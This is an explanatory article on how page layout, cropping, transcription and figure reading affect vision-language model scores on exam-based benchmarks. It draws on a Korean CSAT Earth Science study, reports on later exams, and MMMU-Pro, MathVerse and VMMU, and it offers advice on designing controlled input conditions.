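# Separating input-format effects from model capability in benchmark evaluation: whole-page, per-item and clean-input conditions

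## Why can a wrong benchmark answer have several causes?

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, come from school and university exams whose questions combine text with graphs, maps and diagrams. Researchers usually report a single score, the share of final answers that match the answer key. A model can get a question wrong because it didn't know the science, but also because it didn't find the question on the page, misread a word or read the wrong value from a graph. To tell these causes apart, evaluators give a model the same questions in several formats, such as a scan of the whole page and typed text with the graph attached, and compare the scores.

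### From the page to the answer

In an invented example, question 7 of an earth science exam shows a graph of sea temperature against depth at one place, with a solid line for August and a dashed line for February. The August temperature falls from 24 °C at the surface to 12 °C at 100 metres, while the February temperature falls only from 9 °C to 8 °C over the same depth. The candidate has to choose the month in which nutrient-rich deep water reaches the surface more easily and the temperature at 100 metres in that month. The options are (1) February, 8 °C; (2) February, 12 °C; (3) August, 8 °C; (4) August, 12 °C. Option 1 is correct because warm water floats on cold water, so the large temperature drop in August marks a barrier to mixing that is almost gone in February.

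Question 7 on an exam shares a two-column page with five other questions, and its graph is close to a graph for question 10. An evaluator scans the page and sends the image to a model.

Software first shrinks the image if it is too large and then divides it into small squares called patches. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and a projector converts these lists into visual tokens. The language model processes these alongside the tokens that stand for words. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for its model GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who use the Claude models, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels, with each patch counting as one visual token. If the graph in question 7 is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, it takes up 20 × 15 = 300 of the larger patches or 23 ×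 18 = 414 of the smaller ones, since patches that extend past the edge still count. Google's *Vision understanding* explains that Gemma 4 also averages every three-by-three group of patches into a single token.

Detail can disappear at this stage. Suppose that one dash of the February line and the gap after it take up 16 pixels together, so that two such pairs fit into a 32-pixel square. In *ResVision*, the AllSpark Team (2026) tested patterns this fine on the encoder of Qwen3.8, which produces one token for each 32-pixel square. The team compared two striped squares with the light and dark bars swapped. After the first stage of encoding, the cosine distance between them was 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 2. In the final tokens it was 0.07, which makes them nearly the same. A model may still be able to tell a dashed line from a solid one because the dashed line is paler on average, but the measurement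 shows that fine structure can fade before the language model receives the tokens. In one of the team's examples, a model counted three stripes on a shoe that has four, and counted four once the photograph was enlarged.

The language model then has to accomplish several things that a human candidate does almost without noticing:

- Layout: it has to work out that the page has two columns. If it runs the lines of both columns together, it gets nonsense, or worse, something that almost makes sense.
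- Segmentation: it has to find where question 7 begins and ends, and which of the two neighbouring graphs goes with it.
- Transcription: it has to turn the image of the text into the right characters. A lost zero that makes 100 metres into 10 changes the temperature the model looks for.
- Figure reading: it has to match each line to its month, notice that depth increases downwards, and take off the value at 100 metres.
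- Reasoning: it has to get from an even temperature to an even density, and from there to easy mixing.
- Reporting: it has to give the number of the option it arrived at. A model can work out "February, 8 °C" and still write down option 2.

These are requirements on the answer, not separate programs that run one after the other. A vision-language model has no segmentation module that an engineer could remove and test by itself. It can also work through the requirements in more than one pass, since current models can crop a region of an image, enlarge it and process it again. Errors described as "the model could not see it" also include more than one kind of failure. When the AllSpark Team placed rows of small shapes across ten tokens, a simple classifier recovered the correct count from the visual tokens every time. The language model gave the wrong count in every test with more shapes than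 tokens, so it had failed to use information that had reached it.

### A misreading that looks like bad reasoning

Now suppose the model does everything correctly up to the graph and then matches the two lines to the wrong months. This is plausible because OpenAI's list of known limitations includes graphs where the colour or style of the lines varies, such as solid, dashed and dotted lines. The model picks option 3 and explains roughly that in August the temperature is almost the same from the surface down to 100 metres, so the density is almost the same too, little hinders vertical mixing, and deep water rises easily.

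Every inference in that explanation is sound. A marker who has only the explanation and the answer key would probably conclude that the model failed because it does not know that the sea forms layers in summer. But the same reasoning leads to option 1 when it starts from the correct reading. If the model had used the graph from question 10 instead, it could have explained the wrong data just as fluently.

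Labels for wrong answers therefore need care. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of faulty explanations, uses four: errors of visual perception, knowledge, question comprehension and reasoning. The wording of the answer about August fits a knowledge error as easily as a perception error. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) examined the errors that followed misread diagrams in five models from 2025. In physics problems the most common was a calculation error, at about 40 percent of cases, and in geometry it was a misapplied concept, at just under half. The proportions barely changed with the kind of misreading, so they may reflect how models fail in each subject as much as what a misreading causes. Either way, a calculation error in the transcript is weak evidence that the calculation was the original error.

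A right answer can also have several causes. A model that knows that seas mix in winter can rule out both August options without seeing the graph, then guess between the remaining two and be right half the time. To catch such cases, evaluators run a blind control, in which they remove the figure, the passage or the question itself and check what the model can still answer. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) replaced each image with a white canvas and discarded every question that any of their four models still got right.

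### Items, conditions and gaps

An item is one question of a benchmark or exam, with its text, figures and answer options. An input condition is a fixed way of presenting the same items to a model. Three conditions matter most here, and *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (Ga and Chang, 2025) used all three on a single exam. In the whole-page condition, the model gets an image of a full page that holds several items. In the per-item condition, it gets one image for each item, cropped from the page. In the clean-input condition, it gets each item's text as typed characters and its figures as separate images.

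Each condition takes some of the work off the model and gives it to the evaluator:

| Step | Whole-page | Per-item | Clean-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and segmentation | model | evaluator | evaluator |
| Transcription | model | model | evaluator |
| Figure reading | model | model | model |
| Reasoning and reporting | model | model | model |

A format effect is the change in score caused by changing the input condition while keeping the items the same. The residual gap is the difference between the score in the cleanest condition tested and a perfect or human score. Suppose a model answers 20 of 50 items correctly (40 percent) from whole pages, 29 (58 percent) from cropped items and 36 (72 percent) from clean input. The format effect is 18 percentage points for cropping and another 14 for typing out the text. The residual gap to a perfect score is 28 points.

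Those 28 points may include errors in reading the figure as well as failures of reasoning because, as the table shows, the model still has to read the figure in the clean-input condition. The model that swaps the two lines in question 7's graph can make the same mistake when the graph arrives as a separate file next to perfectly typed text. The item then counts towards the residual gap even though the reasoning was fine. To separate these two causes, an evaluator needs a further condition that also supplies the content of the graph, for instance as a table of temperatures.

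The term modality gap has the narrower meaning of the difference between a model's score on content given as text and its score on the same content given as an image. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, measured it by rendering text-only questions as images. The 14 points in the example also come from switching from pictured to typed text, but they don't measure exactly this gap, because the figures stay images in both conditions and the evaluator has also separated them from the text.

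### What a change in score can reveal

Psychologists and educational testers faced this problem long before vision-language models existed. They call it construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in score that come from something other than the construct, the ability they want to measure. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) gives the example of a subject-knowledge test with needlessly hard reading, which makes poor readers' knowledge scores too low. He also describes the reverse, in which stray clues let some people answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the construct, much as the winter rule does in question 7.

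What counts as irrelevant depends on the purpose of the test, and Messick called it "a tricky and contentious issue". The two-column layout is irrelevant to a test of how much oceanography a model knows, but coping with that layout is part of what a school needs to measure if it wants to know whether a pupil could photograph the exam and get usable answers. Benchmark builders do not always settle the purpose first. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found widespread gaps in the arguments that these benchmarks measure what their makers intend.

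An evaluator can separate these causes with a controlled comparison, which keeps the items fixed, removes one difficulty and measures the change in score. If cropping the page raises a model's score from 40 to 58 percent, something about the whole page was lowering the score, because the questions still test the same science. This method does not require access to the model's internals or rely on the model's explanation of how it reached an answer.

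An 18-point rise in score shows that segmentation accounts for those 18 points only if certain assumptions hold. Experiments that vary the input condition have to test those assumptions as well as the models.

Attributing a score change to one cause assumes, among other things, that the new format removed a single difficulty and changed nothing else. Cropping a page to one item removes the neighbouring items, but it may also keep the image from being shrunk, so the model gets sharper text as well as a simpler layout. The input format can also affect how a model works on a problem. Sun and colleagues report that most of the models they tested wrote far shorter answers when text was given as an image, often skipping the step-by-step working. A higher score on typed text might then come from better reading or from more thorough reasoning.

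Another requirement is information equivalence, meaning that both conditions contain the same task-relevant information. Someone typing out question 7 might add "(see dashed line)" or drop a label from inside the graph. The model would then be answering slightly different questions in the two conditions.

The evaluator also has to assume that one difficulty does not hide another. Suppose a model picks the wrong graph on the full page and, when given the right one, swaps its lines. Cropping fixes the first fault but not the second, so the answer to question 7 is still wrong. Because the score does not change, segmentation appears not to have contributed to the error. If the evaluator had supplied the correct temperatures first, the faults would have been fixed in a different order, and each might have received a different share of the blame.

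A wrong answer can also be due to chance. If a model guesses among four options, some of its wrong answers will become right on another run even when the format stays the same. On a test of 50 items, each such change raises the score by two percentage points.

A label such as "segmentation failure" describes how a model behaved when the evaluator changed something, but it does not fully explain the error. Vo and colleagues, who label errors using a series of controlled tests on each question, warn that their labels are specific to the model and do not prove that every error has a single identifiable source.

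## What happened when one exam was given to models in three formats?

Ga and Chang tested models on one exam in whole-page, per-item and clean-input form and published the results in December 2025. Their study is small, but it lists every answer each model gave in each condition. These answers don't always support the conclusions the researchers drew from the totals.

### One exam, prepared three ways

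The College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) is South Korea's university entrance exam, held every November and named for the following year. Ga and Chang chose the Earth Science I paper from the 2025 exam, which students sat in November 2024. The paper has 20 questions with five options each. Ten are worth two points and ten are worth three, for a total of 50. Many questions depend on a figure, such as a satellite image, a graph of the tilt of the Earth's axis or a diagram of a planet's orbit.

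The models were the May 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three are much less capable than the models the same companies offered by late 2026.

Ga and Chang first gave the models images of the complete exam pages, then images of single questions cropped from those pages, and finally the transcribed text of each question with its extracted figures. They used the same prompt throughout and left the models at their default settings.

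The prompt was the same in every condition, so differences in instructions can't explain a change in score. But someone who uploads a full page might sensibly tell the model to copy out each question before answering it, and the scores don't show how much of the whole-page loss this would have recovered.

### The scores

The models earned these points out of 50:

| Model | Whole-page | Per-item | Clean-input |
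|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 28 | 34 |

Someone who guesses on every question gets one in five right on average, which is worth 10 points. Luck can easily move the score by four or five points either way.

Pro's score doubled when the researchers cropped the pages, a gain of 28 percentage points. Clean input added another 6 points, or 12 percentage points, which left Pro 32 percentage points short of a perfect score. Ga and Chang conclude that Pro had failed mainly at analysing the layout and separating the questions, and that it could reason about the science when given one question at a time. The scores fit that conclusion, but cropping may also have given the model a sharper image.

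The small gains of Flash and GPT-4o are not good evidence of more fundamental limits in reasoning, as Ga and Chang suggest they are. The two models scored 10 and 11 points in the clean-input condition, which Ga and Chang describe as the level of random choice, and a model at that level could be failing at any step. A model that misread every graph would score no better than a guesser, even with flawless reasoning and perfectly typed text. Cropping may well have helped both models find the question without raising their scores, because a later error still spoiled the answer. Their totals show little more than that they could not do this exam in any of the three formats.

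### Misread questions

Some of the whole-page errors are obvious misreadings. GPT-4o read a question about the spectra of galaxies as one about the spectra of meteorites. Flash read question 3, on the melting curve of rock, as a question about rock salt and invented substances such as "fluidal rock salt". It then explained, plausibly, that rock salt can melt when the temperature rises. The Korean words for rock and rock salt, *amseok* and *amyeom*, differ in one syllable, so a small transcription error may have caused the misreading.

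Flash still answered question 3 correctly by choosing option 4, so 2 of the 4 points it earned from whole pages came from a question it had mistaken for a different one. A marker who looked only at the final answers would have missed this error.

Misreadings continued after cropping. In question 5, Flash and GPT-4o confused the spectrum of an ordinary elliptical galaxy with that of a Seyfert galaxy, a type with a very bright core. Ga and Chang discuss this error under optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of pictured text into typed characters. But a spectrum has lines and peaks as well as labels, and typing out the question does not make the lines and peaks easier to read, so part of what the study calls an OCR problem is difficulty reading figures.

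Question 1 shows how hard it can be to tell where an answer went wrong. It involves ripple marks, which moving water leaves in sediment, and mud cracks, which form when mud dries out. Ga and Chang report that Flash and GPT-4o both swapped the two, but the labels they attribute to GPT-4o match the ones they list as correct. GPT-4o's clear mistake came later, when it accepted a statement that the ground had been exposed to dry conditions while the ripple marks were forming. Either the researchers mixed up the labels in their description or GPT-4o's error was one of reasoning from the start. Both models answered question 1 correctly in the clean-input condition.

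### The errors that remained with clean input

In the clean-input condition, Flash and GPT-4o each gave 15 wrong answers and Pro gave 6, for a total of 36. Ga and Chang sorted these answers into four categories, each with two subtypes. When an answer contained two errors, they counted each as half, so the total stayed at 36.

| Category | What it covers | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misreading data in a figure; missing the rule by which a diagram works | 15.5 | 43% |
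| Reasoning | Unsupported leaps; failing to follow a process through space and time | 9 | 25% |
| Knowledge and generation | Inventing facts; applying background knowledge without checking the data | 6 | 17% |
| Concepts | Applying the wrong concept; calculating correctly but missing what the result means | 5.5 | 15% |

Ga and Chang designed this condition to test the models' "pure reasoning abilities", but the largest category of errors is perception, because the models still received the figures as images. In question 9, Pro mixed up the thin and thick lines in a graph's legend and placed a location in the wrong hemisphere. In question 8, it misread the tilt of the Earth's axis, which was about 22.5 degrees in the period concerned. In question 19, GPT-4o read a value off a curve as about 30 degrees instead of 40.

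Other perception errors concern the meaning of a diagram rather than a value in it. None of the three models correctly interpreted a circular chart in question 13 that shows how wind direction and pressure change as a typhoon passes. In question 19, Flash and GPT-4o missed that the vertical axis of a graph shows the direction of magnetic inclination, with a plus or minus sign, as well as its size. Ga and Chang call this a gap between perception and cognition, since the model detects the marks on the page but doesn't connect them to the scientific convention they represent. A student who didn't know the convention might make the same mistake, so these errors closely resemble missing knowledge.

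The 43 percent share also depends on the counting method. Because of the half counts, a misread graph weighs less when the researchers found a second error in the same answer. Counting every wrong answer with at least one perception error gives 19 out of 36, or just over half. For Pro, the figure is five out of six. Those five questions account for 13 of the 16 points Pro lost. Only question 17, worth three points, went wrong through reasoning alone.

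The best model's residual gap is therefore a poor measure of its reasoning. The 13 points cannot all be attributed to figure reading either, because two of the five answers contained a second error, and a model can read a value correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The study cannot separate figure-reading errors from reasoning errors because it had no condition that supplied the contents of the figures.

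The two models with scores near chance also had more perception errors than errors of any other kind. By the half-count method, Flash had 6 perception errors and 5.5 reasoning errors, while GPT-4o had 5.5 perception errors and 2 reasoning errors. This is evidence against the claim that reasoning was what limited their scores.

The error categories are less firm than the decimal figures make them look. In question 3, the model had to check on a pressure-temperature diagram whether rising rock crosses its melting curve. Flash and GPT-4o skipped the check and relied on the general fact that rock can melt when the pressure on it falls. Ga and Chang call this "process hallucination" and class it under knowledge and generation. But a model may also fall back on general knowledge because it cannot read the diagram, and its written explanation would look much the same either way. In question 5, GPT-4o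 assigned the two spectra to the wrong galaxies in both the per-item and clean-input conditions. Ga and Chang treated this as a visual misreading in the per-item condition but as a misapplied concept in the clean-input condition.

A Gemini model helped the researchers classify the errors, and two of the three models tested were also Gemini models. A model that cannot read a certain kind of diagram may not detect that another model has misread it.

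The error table for Flash also seems to contain a clerical error. From question 12 onwards, the descriptions are one row too high. The typhoon chart appears under question 12, although the text and the other two models' tables place it in question 13, and the planetary orbit appears under 17 instead of 18. Question 12 therefore has no description of its own, and the last two rows both seem to concern question 20. The category totals still add up, so this doesn't change the 43 percent, but anyone matching Flash's errors to its answers has to realign the rows first.

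### How much the design can support

Each of the 20 questions is worth 4 or 6 percent of the total score. Ga and Chang apparently ran each model once per condition. Model output is partly random at default settings, so a second run on the same input could have produced different answers.

Between the per-item and clean-input conditions, Pro's score rose by 6 points, from 12 correct answers to 14. This net gain of two came from eight changed results. Pro gained five questions (4, 7, 10, 16 and 19) and lost three (8, 17 and 18). The three it lost made up half of its six errors in the clean-input condition, although it had answered them correctly from cropped images.

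Question 17, the hardest case to interpret, asks candidates to work out from a table which of three components of the universe is ordinary matter, which is dark matter and which is dark energy. Pro answered it correctly from the whole page and from the crop, but failed on the transcribed version. Ga and Chang present this failure as evidence that the model has individual pieces of knowledge but struggles to combine them in a complex problem. However, a single run is not enough to tell whether Pro guessed correctly before, the transcription changed something, or Pro had a bad run.

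All three models failed questions 4, 9, 13 and 19 in the per-item condition, but Pro solved questions 4 and 19 with clean input. It solved question 4, about volcanic islands that form over a hotspot, even from the whole page. These results weaken another of Ga and Chang's conclusions, drawn from the per-item failures, that some kinds of demanding reasoning stay out of reach however good the input format is.

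Across the three conditions, Pro answered 17 of the 20 questions correctly at least once, GPT-4o nine and Flash eight. Luck inflates these counts, since random guessing would get about ten questions right at least once in three attempts. Pro's increase from 14 to 28 points looks too large to be noise, but the smaller differences in the study need a significance test on the item-level answers before anyone relies on them.

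The best model is labelled "Gemini 2.5 Pro Pre", apparently short for preview, in the results for the first two conditions, but "Gemini 2.5 Pro" in the results for clean input. The difference may mean nothing, but if Google had replaced the model in between, the last 6 points would also include the effect of a new version.

The answers had also been public for about six months when Ga and Chang ran their tests, so they may have been in the training data. Memorisation could be mistaken for a format effect, because an exam question in the training data was probably there as text, and a model may recognise the typed version more readily than a picture of it. Flash and GPT-4o scored near chance, which suggests that they had memorised little, but memorisation remains possible for Pro.

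*지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다* (장, 2026) reports that the Korean daily Herald Business gave an AI model four questions from the previous year's Korean-language exam paper without the literary text they were about. The model got all four right, and the chance of doing that by guessing is 1 in 625. It may have worked out the answers from the wording of the options, or it may have already known the exam, which had been public for a year.

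In *2026대학수학능력시험수학영역에서의대규모언어모델평가*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) converted all 46 mathematics questions of the 2026 exam into digital form within two hours of their release, before any model could have trained on them. They then tested 24 models with text, with images, and with text plus figures, using prompts in Korean and in English. Only GPT-5 Codex scored the full 100 points, with text input and a Korean prompt. This design guards against memorized answers better than Ga and Chang's and covers more models, but a mathematics exam has fewer maps and scientific diagrams to misread.

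### The 2027 exam

Students sat the 2027 exam on 19 November 2026, and within a day OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had both scored 450 out of 450 on it. 이 (2026) reported the results for ZDNet Korea in *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은*, using an online dashboard by Gu Yu-gyeom of Soonchunhyang University. Gu entered the questions as text and attached pictures and graphs as images, which makes this a clean-input condition. The models had no search, calculator or other external tools.

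The total uses the maximum points of the real exam, but the models had to answer far more questions than a student does. Gu gave them every elective in Korean and mathematics, along with English, Korean history and all 17 subjects in social studies and science. Gu averaged the elective scores, then averaged the scores for the 17 subjects and doubled that average to give up to 100 points. A score of 450 therefore requires a correct answer to every question in every subject, including Earth Science I. One wrong three-point question in one of the 17 subjects lowers the total by 3 ÷ 17 × 2, or about 0.35 points. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored 449.6, which is consistent with one such error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 449.3, which is consistent with two.

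Astra and Neon have no residual gap on this exam. Because they received the graphs and diagrams as images, they also lost no points by misreading figures, which was the largest source of error for the May 2025 models in the same condition.

Lower in the ranking, the totals are harder to interpret. The best Korean model, K-EXAONE 2.5 from LG AI Research, scored 414.7. It got full marks in mathematics and Korean history, 98 in Korean and 96 in English, but only 70.7 out of 100 in social studies and science. These subjects use many graphs and maps, so weak figure reading would explain the pattern, but so would gaps in scientific knowledge. The model may also not have received the figures, since the models on the dashboard differ in whether they accept images. They also differ in reasoning settings. Gu warns that the results may not match what users of the ordinary websites and apps would get.

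For *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Korea Times reporter Jung (2026) uploaded the exam as PDF files to three ordinary AI products and asked for the answers to 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions. A paid version of Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 correctly. The free version of Perplexity, an AI search service, answered 71 correctly. The free version of ChatGPT answered every English question correctly but only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions.

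Giving a model a PDF does not fix the input format, because a PDF can hold typed characters, images or both, and the software decides which of them the model gets. Claude reported that the formulas arrived as garbled text and that it converted the pages into images and worked from those. It also ran Python code to check two probability questions. If that account is accurate, Claude switched from a faulty text condition to something like the whole-page condition and still made no mistakes. Perplexity, by contrast, left questions on a chart and a function graph unanswered because it could not reliably extract the visual information from the files.

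Perplexity's one wrong answer concerned the area of a triangle inside a hexagonal prism. When asked later, the system said it had answered without completing a reliable calculation and could not tell whether it had also misread the diagram. Of ChatGPT's 14 missing mathematics answers, only two were wrong, and it had marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. Jung notes that the timings were approximate and that settings and tool use differed, so the test is not a controlled ranking.

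Other reporters took the 2027 exam with smart glasses, which photograph the paper from the wearer's head. 박 (2026), in *AI 글래스 쓰고 국어영역 모의 수능 만점 기대한 결과*, wore Meta's Ray-Ban glasses for the Korean-language paper, finished six questions in 50 minutes and got none right. The glasses had no display, so the reporter had to speak to them and listen to the replies. Getting the first page recognised took about ten minutes. The first question asks for the one unsuitable statement out of five, but the assistant replied that all five were suitable. It often failed to answer when a reading passage and its questions were on different pages, and English terms in the Korean text slowed it down. Processing was noticeably faster when the reporter took a photograph instead of using the voice command.

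On the same day, 채 (2026), in *AI안경 쓰고 수능 풀어보니… 수학 15분 만에 풀고 90점 획득*, scored 90 points on the mathematics paper in 15 minutes with another pair of glasses, made by the Chinese company Rokid. Tapping the frame took a photograph, and about ten seconds later the number of an option appeared on the lens. The week before, Jung (2026), in *AI glasses solve 4 CSAT math questions in 10 seconds*, found that Rokid glasses displayed the correct answers to all four mock mathematics questions on a page in under ten seconds, though at times they failed to read a question clearly or stopped responding.

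### Why these results do not measure a format effect

Pro scored 28 percent from whole pages in 2025, Astra scored 100 percent from clean input in 2026, and smart glasses scored between 0 and 90 points. The differences between these results are not format effects, because no two results come from the same model and the same items.

The model, the exam and the format all changed between Pro's 28 percent and Astra's 100 percent, and the scoring changed from one science paper to a total across all subjects. The two scores alone don't show how much each change contributed to the gap of 72 percentage points. Pro's clean-input score of 68 percent is a better comparison because the format is roughly the same as Astra's. For the same reason, the remaining 32 points cannot be a format effect. They reflect a better model, possibly an easier exam, and some luck.

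The smart glasses results are also a poor comparison, because the two reporters used different devices on different subjects, and one relied mostly on voice commands while the other took photographs. The zero score is also based on only six questions, and someone guessing at random would get all six five-option questions wrong about a quarter of the time. The Korean-language paper has long passages that run across pages, whereas most mathematics questions fit into one photograph. The split passages are a plausible reason for the difference, but testing this would require taking the same paper with the same glasses and each passage placed next to its questions.

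Even the results for Claude Opus 5.5, which was tested in both the dashboard and the Korea Times test, do not isolate the effect of format, because Jung let it run code and Gu did not, and Jung's test covered only two subjects. Full marks from the PDFs suggest that a messy file need not hurt a current model that can choose how to process it, but they do not measure how much a fixed page image affects scores.

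The dashboard would be a good starting point for measuring a format effect. Astra made no errors on the 2027 exam with clean input. If someone gave it the same questions as whole pages, with the same settings and also without tools, any points it lost would be due to the format or chance.

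## How should a sequence of input conditions be designed?

Giving a model the same exam as page images and as typed text shows how much the format matters, but not why. To find the cause, an evaluator needs intermediate conditions that each remove one difficulty. Three benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 included some of these conditions, and their results show how easily a comparison can go wrong.

### Change one difficulty at a time

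If two things change between conditions, later analysis can't separate their effects on the score. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by changing the number of options and the input format in separate steps. It took 1,730 college-level multiple-choice questions with figures and first raised the number of options from about four to about ten. It then put each ten-option question in a screenshot or photo together with its figure, so that the model got no typed question. GPT-4o scored 64.7 percent with four options, 54.0 with ten, and 49.7 when the ten-option question was in the image. Without the middle condition, an evaluator would have attributed the whole 15-point loss to presenting the question as an image, when 10.7 points came from the extra options.

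The remaining 4.3 points could have more than one cause, because the annotators varied the backgrounds, fonts and font sizes of the pictured questions. The model had to handle this variation as well as read text from the images.

Cropping a question out of a page removes the neighbouring questions, but it usually also enlarges the text the model receives. Ga and Chang used page images of about 3509 by 4963 pixels and crops that averaged 2200 by 1400. If a model's software shrank every image to at most 2,000 pixels on its longer side, it would reduce the page to 40 percent of its original scale but the average crop only to 91 percent, so the letters in the crop would reach the model more than twice as tall. To measure the effect of the neighbouring questions alone, the evaluator has to shrink the page first and then crop the question from it. Size limits differ between models, so the evaluator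 has to work out how much to shrink the page for each one.

Scores on MMMU-Pro have risen considerably since 2024. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89 percent, without stating the input format. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* used only the four-option typed format. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first there with 90.64 percent, slightly above the 88.6 percent estimated for the best human experts. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because the scores have saturated. Neither leaderboard compares typed and pictured versions, so the high scores don't show how much of the 2024 format effect remains.

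### Keep the information the same, and have people check it

A format comparison also fails if one version contains something that the other lacks. The best way to check for this is to have people take the test in every condition.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MathVerse*, did this with 2,612 high-school mathematics problems that come with diagrams. They divided the text of each problem into descriptions of what the diagram plainly shows, properties that a reader could in principle see in it (such as two parallel lines), essential values (such as a length of 6) and the question itself. Annotators then moved this information between text and diagram to make six versions of each problem. The scores below are the percentages of correct final answers on a subset of 788 problems, for OpenAI's GPT-4V and for ten college students:

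| Version | Text | Image | GPT-4V | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Descriptions, properties, values, question | Diagram | 54.7 | 71.2 |
| Text-lite | Properties, values, question | Diagram | 41.4 | 70.9 |
| Text-only | Descriptions, properties, values, question | None | 48.7 | 41.7 |
| Vision-intensive | Values, question | Diagram | 34.9 | 61.4 |
| Vision-dominant | Properties, question | Diagram with values | 34.4 | 68.3 |
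| Vision-only | None | Diagram with values, properties, question | 31.6 | 66.7 |

Removing the descriptions made almost no difference to the students' scores, which suggests that the diagram contained the same information. GPT-4V lost 13.3 points without the descriptions, so it had relied on them.

When the annotators removed the properties from the text, the students lost 9.5 points and GPT-4V lost only 6.5. Zhang and colleagues concluded from the small losses of most models that models perceive such properties moderately well. But the students lost more than GPT-4V, so the diagrams probably didn't supply all the information removed from the text. For example, two lines that look parallel in a drawing may not be parallel. The change from text-lite to vision-intensive therefore made some problems harder for any reader, and doesn't measure perception alone.

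Yue and colleagues did not run this check for MMMU-Pro. They estimated human performance from an earlier test and assumed that people would do equally well when the questions were shown as images. The assumption is plausible for a sharp screenshot, but nobody tested it on the photos.

Typed text also needs checking, because transcription can lose or add information. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared two formats of 2,548 Vietnamese questions, most of them from school exams and driving tests. The integrated format combined the text and figure in a single image, while the separated format gave the model typed text and a crop of the figure. OpenAI's o3 transcribed all the questions, and people cropped the figures by hand. A person corrected the transcriptions of 210 questions for a different experiment, but the full comparison used automatic transcription.

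The evaluators also tested o3, the model that transcribed the questions. If o3 misreads a word in the image, its transcription will probably contain the same mistake, so typed text doesn't remove that error for o3, and its measured gain of 2.61 points from separated input may be too low. Other models may lose points to transcription mistakes that they would not have made. It is safer to have two people transcribe each question independently and a third compare both versions with the page.

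MathVerse scores have also risen, but the reported results are hard to compare. *Guided Verifier* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scores 65.2 percent on the text-dominant version and 31.7 percent on the vision-only version. *VeriEvol* (2026) reports 70.5 percent on the vision-only version for a model trained for visual mathematics. LLM Stats' *MathVerse-Mini* lists only Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, at 85 percent, and does not break the score down by version. The gap between the text-dominant and vision-only versions has not closed for every model. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that Vision-SR1 scores 53.0 percent on the former and 33.9 percent on the latter.

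### Fix the prompt, the limits and the scoring

Changing the prompt can affect a score more than changing the input format. On MMMU-Pro's typed ten-option questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7 percent when asked for a direct answer and 55.0 percent when asked to reason step by step, a difference of 12.3 points. Putting the question into an image lowered its score by only 7 points. Yue and colleagues reported the better of the two prompts for each format, so some of their format comparisons may also reflect a change of prompt. An evaluator can use one prompt throughout or try every prompt in every condition, but shouldn't pick the best prompt separately for each condition.

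The same prompt can be a harder task under one input condition than another. Ga and Chang prompted the models to write out the problem as text, give the answer and explain it. Copying a typed question is trivial, but a model given a page of five questions has to transcribe and explain all five in a single response.

The output limit should be well above what the longest condition needs. Vals AI allowed 8,192 tokens per response, or 16,384 for models that reason at length before answering. A model that needs 4,000 tokens for one question needs 24,000 for six, so it would run out before the end of the page, and the unanswered questions would look like segmentation failures. Even with a higher limit, the evaluator should count the responses that were cut off. Reasoning effort must also stay the same across conditions, since a model set to think longer about cropped questions might do better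 for that reason alone.

A model that can crop and enlarge images can split a whole page into single questions by itself, which removes the difficulty that the evaluator wants to measure. Tools should therefore be off in every diagnostic condition. A separate run with tools on can then show how much of the lost performance the model can recover.

The scoring rule can even reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues reported that Qwen-VL-Max scored 5.1 points higher on the text-only version of MathVerse than on the text-dominant version, which includes the diagram. Their score gave 70 percent of the weight to the reasoning steps and 30 percent to the final answer. When only final answers were counted, the model did 1.8 points worse without the diagram. InternLM-XComposer2, their other example, did 5.6 points better without the diagram by the first measure and 5.8 points worse by the second. Partial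 credit for reasoning can be useful, but neither model gave more correct final answers without the diagram.

Evaluators also have to extract the chosen option from each response. *PEAR* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge responses whose layout kept a standard scoring program from finding a valid answer. In VMMU, Dang and colleagues could extract an answer from only 77 percent of Llama 4 Maverick's responses to integrated images. The model scored 38.4 percent in that format and 52.1 percent with separated text. If responses with no extractable answer counted as wrong, Maverick got about half of the others right (38.4 ÷ 0.771 ≈ 49.7 percent). Most of its 13.7-point gain could then be due to better-formatted answers, provided that answers could be extracted from nearly all its responses to separated input. Reporting the extraction rate for each condition would show whether this was the case.

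A suspiciously low score is a good reason to look at the raw responses. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.8 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, while Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.9 percent. A fault in the setup is a more likely explanation for the low score than a lack of knowledge.

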